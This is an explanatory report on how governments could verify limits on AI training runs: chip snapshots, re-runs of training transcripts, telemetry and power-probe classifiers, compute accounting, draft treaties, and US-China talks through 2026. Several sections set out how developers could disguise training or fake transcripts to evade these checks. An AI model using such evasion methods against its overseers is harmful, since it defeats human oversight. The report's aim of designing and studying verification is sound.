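An inspector can identify a whole run from one chip. Each chip holds only a fragment of the model, but that fragment depends on all the data and settings that came before, so an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one. To stop a developer from reporting a long run as several short ones, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated by a public method. In the example, the inspector would find that the second model started from the first model's final weights, and would know that the two runs were one.

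Inspectors would sample chips much as they would with a chip registry, but they must allow for chips that recorded nothing by chance. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot every ten days, so about 95% of chips would have at least one after a month. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations within a month of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, they would need to examine about 24,300 a year, nearly a quarter of the owner's chips.

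Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor training runs of 10^25 operations worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

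The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the threshold of 10^26 operations, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold cannot show that the run exceeds it. A regulator can close this gap by setting the detection threshold at half the legal one, which requires about twice as many inspections.

The design also needs a complete list of chips. Shavit would start the list at the factories that make them, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the size that efficient AI chips require. Chips already sold are harder to cover, because many lacked the necessary security features and governments might be unable to find some of them.

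A bigger weakness is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and in 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way for firmware to tell this work from AI training. Until somebody found one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips, and the system could guarantee only that no forbidden run had happened on the chips they had agreed to have monitored. Developers would also need transcripts for small permitted runs, because a fragment of a model's weights does not show how large the training run was.

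Shavit presented the proposal as a high-level design, not something ready to build, and left the verification of transcripts as an open problem.

### What re-running a segment can prove

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of checking a training transcript by repeating parts of the run. The method was meant to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it. The owner saves checkpoints and a record of the data used at each step, and a verifier repeats selected segments of the training.

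Repeating an entire training run to verify it would take as much compute as the original and would not produce the same final weights. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware accumulate, even when the starting weights and the order of the data are identical.

Jia and colleagues measured how closely repeated training reproduces the original weights, using two image-recognition networks trained for 78,000 steps each. They expressed the error as a fraction of the difference between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the smaller network's entire run gave about 0.96, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Software settings that reduce randomness lowered this to about 0.57, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not help with the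 larger network.

Short segments avoid most of the problem. Saving a checkpoint after each pass through the training data, which many developers already do, kept the error well below 1. Jia and colleagues recommended checking the largest changes in the weights, since faked checkpoints tend to have big jumps between them.

A verifier still has to accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating. Later researchers found ways to produce fake proofs that passed the original checks. Shavit's problem is also harder than the one Jia and colleagues studied, because a government hiding a forbidden run might pay twice the cost of the original, whereas a thief has no reason to fake a proof if doing so costs more than training the model.

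In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added two checks to the segment re-runs to try to deal with this better-funded cheat.

One proposed method uses a public formula to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing even one data point changes the whole order, so a developer cannot arrange the data to steer a false run towards the weights it already has.

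The other check looks for signs of recent learning. A model briefly fits the data it has just seen better than data it has not seen. Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), saving 18 checkpoints. On average, the effect for each segment of data was strongest in the checkpoint saved immediately after it. They found the same pattern in the published Pythia models they tested, which had between 70 million and about a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger models.

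This test let Choi and colleagues detect a transcript that joined two separate runs, and another with invented checkpoints in the middle. It could not reveal extra data that the developer had left out of the transcript, because the verifier had no copy of that data to test. Re-running a segment of training did reveal the extra data, even when it made up only 5% of the segment and came from a different source. But the verifier has to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added in a few places would go undetected.

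If the verifier tests 1% of the data, the two new checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the original run. For a run of 10^26 operations, a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 15 days at peak speed to perform them. Re-running 1% of the training would take nearly another 12 days. The cluster would be small compared with the developer's, but somebody would have to build it with chips similar enough to reproduce the training.

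Confidentiality also depends on that cluster, because the protocol as tested gives the verifier the data, weights and code. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, could in principle avoid this disclosure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than inference (running a finished model) because the proof must also cover the weight adjustments and the random choices of data.

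Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, still call proving a full training process "prohibitively expensive". Their system instead proves properties of the finished model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this takes 131 seconds for the operations the system covers, and an auditor can check the proof in under half a second. Such a proof could help enforce a rule about what a model may do, but it would not show how many operations were used to train the model or whether the developer trained another one.

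### Six layers of checks

Shavit's design depends on firmware that reports accurately from chips the developer holds, and a state might be able to defeat the tamper protections. Later designs rely less on the chip. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Each could verify compliance alone if states implemented it fully, and together they would make up for one another's weaknesses.

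| Layer | What it could show | What it depends on | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Secure chips and trustworthy suppliers | Unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted | Someone must still design or identify the taps and develop the analysis |
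| Power meters and other sensors, with partial re-running | Whether declared work is reproducible and adds up to the expected total | A trusted cluster, sealed servers and good estimates of normal use | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Enough people knowing, and one of them reporting it | Ready to implement, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the developer's account | Accomplices being unable to lie convincingly | Simple, with precedents, effectiveness unclear |
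| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Agencies having access to the right information | Established, effectiveness unclear |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, but they were judging engineering that has not yet been done. They expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance much sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's view, from earlier work, that preparation could reduce the difficulties to "levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control".

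*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It described many of the ideal solutions as not yet feasible, but argued that physical access, such as inspections inside data centres, could often take their place. Whether verification is ready therefore depends partly on how much intrusion a developer will tolerate, since an inspector who can enter the building and open the servers needs less cryptography.

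The export-control checks described earlier could also provide practice for verifying international agreements. Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing verification methods on exported chips before relying on them for that purpose. This would give experience of finding and inspecting chips, but little of re-running anyone's training.

### Telling training from other work

Classifying workloads could help with chips that do something other than AI training, the problem Shavit left open. Chips already report measurements such as power use, temperature and memory use, which reveal nothing about the data or the model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such measurements once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their 1,404 runs included training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

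One classifier identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a chip was training. The researchers then tried 20 families of methods for disguising training. For each family, they trained the classifier on the other 19 and tested it on that one. It detected more than 90% of the work in 15 families, but its accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%. Training is difficult to hide completely because calculating the weight adjustments takes about twice as many operations as processing the data, and those operations use energy.

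The false alarm rate was about 3%. At that rate, around 300 chips would be wrongly flagged in a data centre with 10,000 chips running inference for customers. An inspector could wait for repeated flags, but an unusual inference job might look like training every time. Classification therefore works best for choosing which chips to investigate.

The classifier also depends on the readings being true. A company that rents chips usually cannot change what the cloud provider's machines report, so a provider could use the classifier on its customers fairly soon. A company that owns its chips controls the software that reads the counters and could report false figures. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware prevents this.

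In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) moved the measurement outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and sampled the signal ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was that the power signal went quiet while the chip updated the weights, probably because memory speed limits that stage.

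In tests, four disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. A classifier trained on other disguises caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth was much harder to detect, although an extra rule to recognise the weight update raised detection to at least 98%. The results are encouraging, but they come from one chip. A data centre might need thousands of probes, somebody to protect them from tampering, and probably a regulator's staff on site. The probe also cannot show which model the chip was training or how large the run was.

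Besides probes, timing and memory measurements could be an alternative to the chip's own counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores them for cases where neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. The measurements give statistical signs that a chip is busy, which is less information than the classifiers provide.

### Recorded traffic and repeated calculations

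Chips in a training run constantly exchange data, so a device on the cables between them can collect evidence without relying on the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues place the flexHEG designs in this category. They note that engineers could add some versions to existing hardware, though the strongest would need redesigned equipment next to the chips. The main gap was that nobody had yet shown how to analyze a cluster's internal traffic to confirm that it ran only the declared work.

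*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The developer could not later change its account of the inputs and outputs, and an inspector could replay selected work in a secure cluster. The hashes provide raw evidence but do not directly prevent hidden work. Somebody must still show that the declared work accounts for all the computing done in the cluster.

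Replaying the work is much more convincing if it gives exactly the same result. If small differences are normal, a developer can blame any mismatch on rounding, and might use the allowed variation to hide changes to its software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of language models on four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. An inspector might therefore be able to use different chips from the developer's. But the result applies to inference, and Jia and colleagues found that errors accumulate during training.

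### Adding up a data centre's work

Server-level or building-level sensors support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The inspector uses power measurements to estimate how much computing a data centre could have done, and compares this with the work the developer declared. The inspector then re-runs part of the declared work to confirm it, and any computing left unexplained needs investigating.

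The larger the cluster, the more accurately an inspector has to account for its computation. At peak speed, 20,000 H100s could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, so a hidden run of 10^26 would be about 16% of the total. For 100,000 H100s, it would be about 3%. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak, these shares would rise to about 40% and 8%. An inspector could probably notice the missing work at the smaller data centre, but would need good records to find it at the larger one. Baker and colleagues list modelling normal chip use and its power signature among the unsolved problems.

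Finding undeclared data centres requires other methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests looking for unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports and financial transactions. Governments can monitor these without another country's permission. This can reveal large facilities but is less effective against deliberate concealment and violations in software. Inspections provide stronger evidence but need the host country's agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed international agreements using several categories, one of which is visible and infrared satellite images.

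Employees might know what a hidden data centre is computing, because a large secret run would need engineers and people to supply the data and maintain the machines. Baker and colleagues propose interviewing staff and giving them narrowly defined channels for reporting violations privately. These checks apply to all data centres, including hidden ones. They are less useful if only a few loyal people know about the run, and a government that sponsors the cheating may also threaten anyone who reports it. Baker and colleagues therefore consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own state. They also warn that any improved lie-detection technology could be abused.

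### Training and serving customers on the same chips

Reinforcement learning makes training runs harder to verify. A developer has its model attempt tasks, scores the attempts with a program or another model, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same kind of work as answering customers. A developer with 20,000 H100s might serve customers during the day and use the same chips for reinforcement learning at night.

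The regulator first has to define in the rule which operations count as training, because better measurement cannot settle that. If a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning take 9 × 10^25 operations and the weight adjustments take 2 × 10^25, the run exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the attempts count.

Both teams had the most trouble classifying small weight updates mixed into inference. Even a perfect classifier would not show whether an update broke the rule, because the developer is allowed to do some reinforcement learning.

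Transcripts are also less reliable for reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to it, because the data does not exist when training starts, so the developer cannot commit to its order. They do describe a version for data that arrives in large batches, with a new random seed for each batch. That version might work for reinforcement learning that collects many attempts before each update. But the developer's own model generates the attempts, so an inspector would also have to check that the developer had not made them up.

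*DiFR* (2025) offers a possible way to do this. Language models choose each token partly at random, and software generates the random numbers from a seed. An inspector with the seed can compare the recorded output with what a trusted copy of the model would produce. Problems that affect the whole system should show up in a random sample, so the inspector does not need to check every attempt. The inspector could then repeat the scoring and the weight update, although the scoring would be difficult to repeat if it relied on human judgement or on websites that had since changed.

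These checks work on reinforcement learning that the developer has declared. To find an undeclared run, the inspector would also have to account for customer traffic, perhaps by rerunning a sample of it, which would contain private conversations. Rerunning the sample inside a trusted cluster would limit the exposure, but customers might still object, and the developer may have promised to delete their data before the check could be done.

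A regulator could avoid some of this by requiring separate chips for training and for serving customers. The serving chips could use the restricted network links described earlier, which are too slow for large-scale training. Inspectors could then concentrate on the training cluster. Developers could no longer use idle serving chips for reinforcement learning at night, and might need to buy more chips to do the same work.

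## International agreements to monitor training

Many of these checks need an inspector inside the data centre, and a government can send inspectors into another country only if that country consents. Governments would have to agree on who inspects whom, what triggers an inspection and what happens to a state that breaks the rules. Since 2023 researchers, company leaders and the head of the United Nations have backed versions of such an agreement. By early December 2026 no governments had signed or publicly begun to negotiate one.

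### An agency like the one for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably need a similar agency. The international authority they proposed would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, test it against safety standards and restrict how the developer used the resulting system. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supported an agency on the IAEA model, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

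In the scheme OpenAI's leaders proposed, the size of a project triggers an inspection, so inspectors don't need to suspect anyone of wrongdoing. The proposal did not set out what would follow a breach, and the IAEA's example offers little guidance. The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council, which decides on any punishment. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, and such an agency would mainly inspect developers in those two countries.

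In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, for example by licensing large training runs, and the organisation would audit the government. This is roughly how civil aviation works, where the UN's aviation agency examines national regulators and they examine the airlines. If a country lost its certificate, certified countries would refuse imports that relied on its AI and could stop selling it chips. No single state could veto that penalty, but it would work only if the country's trading partners were willing to lose the trade, which they might not be if the country were the United States or China.

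### Draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that would ban training above an agreed number of operations. It takes some principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It leaves the agency that would enforce the ban to later negotiations.

A more detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Each party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's 2023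 order, and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

An owner with fewer than 16 H100s could hardly break the cap of 10^24 operations alone, because even 16 would need two years at their theoretical peak to perform that many. The drawback is that such a low chip threshold would require monitoring many sites. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, whereas the November 2026 rule on remote access starts at about 758 H100s.

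Under MIRI's draft agreement, a technical body set up by the parties would track chips, monitor declared clusters and inspect other sites if it had evidence against them. A state that broke the rules could face escalating measures, including force against its AI facilities as a last resort. Parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop non-parties from building superintelligence, and only parties could own chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. MIRI acknowledges that this is a stronger commitment than the NPT's, but argues that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. A country that does not share this fear would probably see the draft as a threat.

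The United States and China could also monitor each other without an agency. The layered checks that Baker and colleagues described would suit this, because they include devices that both sides have vetted. Each country's inspectors would visit the other's data centres, at random or after a suspicious reading. No higher authority would rule on a breach, so the main penalty would be that the other side resumed its own large training runs. That should deter a government that benefits from the agreement, but not one that expects to be far ahead before its rival finds out.

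### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and requires all its other members to accept full inspection. AI monitoring would instead have to focus on the two leading countries, since they are the ones most worth inspecting. A closer precedent is the series of treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other. The last of them, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. A Chinese professor of international relations noted in VietnamPlus' *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ-Trung-Nga phát thông điệp về hợp tác* (2026) that the treaty expired in February 2026 without renewal.

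Nuclear inspectors measure material by weight, and the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. Chips are easier to count in some ways, because they are numbered and come from few factories. But algorithms keep improving, so negotiators would have to keep lowering any cap on chips, and each reduction would cover more owners who use their chips for ordinary work.

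Dual use is also a bigger problem for chips than for uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, so an inspector can tell the two apart from a sample. But an inspector cannot tell from an ordinary chip what it has been used to compute.

The chemical industry is a better comparison, since some chemicals are used in both ordinary products and nerve agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state. No member is known to have used that power since the convention took effect in 1997. An AI treaty that relied on one government accusing another might have the same problem, which is an argument for routine inspections.

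A developer could also benefit from a violation sooner than a state that diverted nuclear material. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of weapons-usable material within about a month. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could in theory finish a run of 10^26 operations well before a monthly visit, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring or records that the developer could not alter. The finished model would fit on a few hard drives, and the developer could send a copy abroad before inspectors arrived.

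How much a state would gain by cheating depends on how AI develops. If one forbidden run could produce a system that improved itself, being caught afterwards might not matter. If progress is more gradual, a run slightly above the cap might give a lead of some months, but the violator would still need many chips to use the model widely, and other states would have time to respond. A verification system that is good enough if progress is gradual could be useless if a single run can lead to self-improvement.

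Finally, inspecting a training run could expose more secrets than inspecting nuclear weapons. Under New START, the host could cover the warheads on a missile because the inspector only had to count them. But an inspector who re-runs part of a training run in a data centre could copy the model. The trusted cluster is supposed to prevent this, but somebody has to supply its chips. China already suspects American chips of containing backdoors, and Washington would be unlikely to trust a Chinese cluster with American models.

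### What governments agreed instead

Governments have mostly issued declarations. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It commits them to cooperate on research and encourages developers to be open about their plans for handling risks, but it sets no compute threshold and provides for no inspections.

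At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that the companies would set themselves. China signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The summit in New Delhi a year later did not create an inspection system either.

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the nearest thing to a shared technical body. Its members compare methods for testing models, but membership gives them no right to enter a data centre or measure a training run. China was not a founding member.

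### The US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed a US-China dialogue on AI at a summit in Washington. In a fact sheet, the White House described a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" suggests the technology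 is fake. China's foreign ministry calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, but said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The published outcomes do not mention inspections or limits on training. The planned US-China incident channel could still lead towards monitoring, because each government would need to know what its own companies were doing. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). An AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely reason to notify.

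Without verification, however, a government receiving such a notice would have to take the other's word for it. Suppose an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power grid. Washington could say it was an accident, but Beijing would have no way to check. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

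Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no military limits (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

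The promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would also be very hard to check. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An outsider can at least estimate the size of a training run from chips and electricity, but would have much less evidence of whether an officer really considered a machine's recommendation before approving it.

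The follow-up exchange due by November was separate from the Shenzhen meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for November 27. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had taken place, so it may have happened quietly or been delayed. Nothing public suggests that monitoring of training was on the agenda.

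The dialogue may not last. It is tied to the trade consultations, and the trade truce between the two countries expires in January, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in December. The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

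The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though China would keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out a UN inspection agency while he is president.

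### Calls to control the pace

In 2026 some of the demand for controls came from inside the AI industry. An open letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", called for tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Limiting the pace requires something measurable, and computing power is a candidate because automated research uses a lot of it.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

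Evaluators who work inside a company could see far more than an inspector who visits a few times a year. But the two companies' pledge is voluntary, so they could withdraw it, and it does not bind Chinese developers. It would reassure Chinese officials only if they trusted the evaluators or could check their findings.

Trump rejected a slowdown two weeks later, saying after the September summit that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led China by one to two years, and that a country in the lead should not open its technology to the other side.

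In November Trump spoke more favourably of rules. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On 20 November he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). These remarks most likely mean that he would accept rules against accidents and dangerous uses, but not limits on how fast American companies can advance. Most of the monitoring proposals are meant to enforce such limits.

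Some members of Congress want to go much further. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called in late November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA reported that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the danger of losing control of AI.

### Whether verification or agreement must come first

Advocates of preparing verification first argue that leaders can only make agreements they can check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections they would need to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from a distance, and underground testing continued. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system,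 and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing it.

An AI agreement could fail in the same ways. If an accident persuaded Washington and Beijing to cap training in 2027, they might have a few months to act, but network taps, trusted clusters and secure chips could take years to develop and install. The two governments would have to rely on promises or on simpler methods such as inspections and interviews. Developing verification methods in advance could also make leaders more willing to agree. Trump has said he worries about opening up American technology, and a tested method that revealed little about a model would partly address that concern.

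Supporters of seeking agreement before developing verification can point to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Scientists began work on a seismic monitoring system in the 1970s, two decades before the treaty opened for signature in 1996. The network now has about 300 stations and has detected all of North Korea's declared tests. The treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, even though its verification works well.

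The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War, until Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a deal. He signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and by the following summer American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory. Governments that want an agreement can also tell engineers what a verification system must check. A system that checks compliance with a cap on computing operations differs from one that looks for automated research, and a company has little reason to open a working data centre for tests until it knows which one a government will require.

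The historical cases suggest that political will is the harder condition to meet, and MIRI accepts that it does not yet exist for its own draft. But these cases are not a reason to delay the technical work until it does. Gorbachev's inspectors needed little new science to watch a factory gate and measure missiles, whereas verifying a training run still depends on unsolved research problems. A government could fund that research before it wanted a treaty, and this would cost far less than slowing its own developers. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could test some of the methods on real training runs, if the companies allowed it. Testing whether the methods work on an uncooperative developer would be harder, and no Chinese laboratory has made a similar offer.

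## Did politics and industry stop these proposals?

The American proposals may have stalled because nobody in power wanted them after January 2025. Alternatively, enough people in power may have wanted them, but chip and cloud companies defeated them. Each explanation could be true of some proposals but not others.

### The two arguments

The missing-demand argument has four premises:

1. The proposals to report training runs, large clusters and foreign customers' AI training came from Biden administration officials who wanted to know what AI developers were doing.
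2. Those officials worked through executive orders and draft rules, which a new administration can cancel or ignore.
3. They lost power on 20 January 2025.
4. Nobody who replaced them wanted the same information enough to ask for it.

If all four premises are true, the proposals would have lapsed even if no company had objected. The fourth may be too mild, because the Trump administration lacked interest in overseeing AI developers and also tried to stop the states from doing so. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered "onerous", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

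The industry-resistance argument needs three premises:

1. Enough officials or legislators wanted the measures to adopt them.
2. Chip and cloud companies opposed the measures and had the money, access or arguments to affect the decision.
3. Without that opposition, the measures would have become law.

If the proposals failed for lack of demand, legislators would have ignored the drafts and offered no replacements, and companies would have had little reason to spend money opposing the proposals. If industry resistance was the cause, bills would have found sponsors and won votes, then lost their strictest clauses or been dropped late in negotiations.

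These predictions can be misleading. A legislator who expects to lose to Nvidia may never write a bill, so the absence of a bill can also result from industry power. And a president who dislikes a bill for his own reasons can have it removed without any company asking.

### Denying chips to China, or overseeing AI

Officials' aims for the proposals also matter. Some wanted to deny computing power to China, while others, including in California, wanted to oversee AI development for safety. A location check mostly helps with the first aim, and a report on a training run of 10^26 operations helps with the second.

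If the first aim kept its supporters after January 2025 and the second lost them, only proposals that served denial should have come back. The record fits this fairly well:

| Proposal | Main purpose | January 2025 to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and clusters | Overseeing AI | Trump revoked the order behind them, and no federal replacement followed |
| Reports on foreign customers training large models | Overseeing AI | Dormant |
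| International monitoring of training | Overseeing AI | No known negotiations |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Tracing hackers | Dormant, though the 2021 order survives |
| Location checks | Denying chips to China | In a bill since May 2025, and partly adopted by Nvidia |
| Licences for renting chips to Chinese companies | Denying chips to China | In force since 19 November 2026 |
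| Chip registry | Denying chips to China | No known bill, though BIS receives reports on some shipments |

The registry shows that serving denial was not enough, because it needed a sponsor as well.

One abandoned rule does not fit either aim neatly. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a licensing system for foreign data centres that the Commerce Department drafted in early 2026. Operators would have had to disclose their business activities and how they used their infrastructure, and customers would have had to allow American inspectors on site. Anyone wanting 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

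That would have given Washington more information about foreign clusters than any measure it has adopted, although the policy's purpose was to spread American technology and attract investment. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

### How the GAIN AI Act left the defence bill

The best-documented case of a company opposing a chip bill and getting what it wanted is the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have given American customers priority over buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It was meant to keep chips from those buyers and involved no monitoring. Its sponsors tried to attach it to the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act.

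Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill in September 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). On 10 September the House passed its own version of the bill by 231 votes to 196, without the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act or the Remote Access Security Act (Akin Gump, *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions*, 2025). The Senate's version included GAIN, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it (Nextgov, *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025).

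In late September David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already urging Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. The administration feared that the act would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent sales deals with China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Officials asked Congress again in November to reject it (Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025)). On 3 December Huang met Trump and leading legislators in Washington. The negotiators left the act out, and Huang called the decision "wise", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

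The White House had opposed the bill for more than two months before Huang's meeting, so the meeting may not have caused the bill to fail. Nvidia may have persuaded officials earlier, or they may have agreed with the company all along.

Industry was also divided. Microsoft and Amazon supported GAIN because it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia and its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed it, as did the president's staff, and their side won.

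Industry and the White House could keep a provision out of the same defence bill, but they failed to add one of their own. A coalition of technology companies, backed by Sacks, wanted the bill to stop states from regulating AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that on 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for that measure. Blocking a law is generally easier than passing one, because a bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, and opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages.

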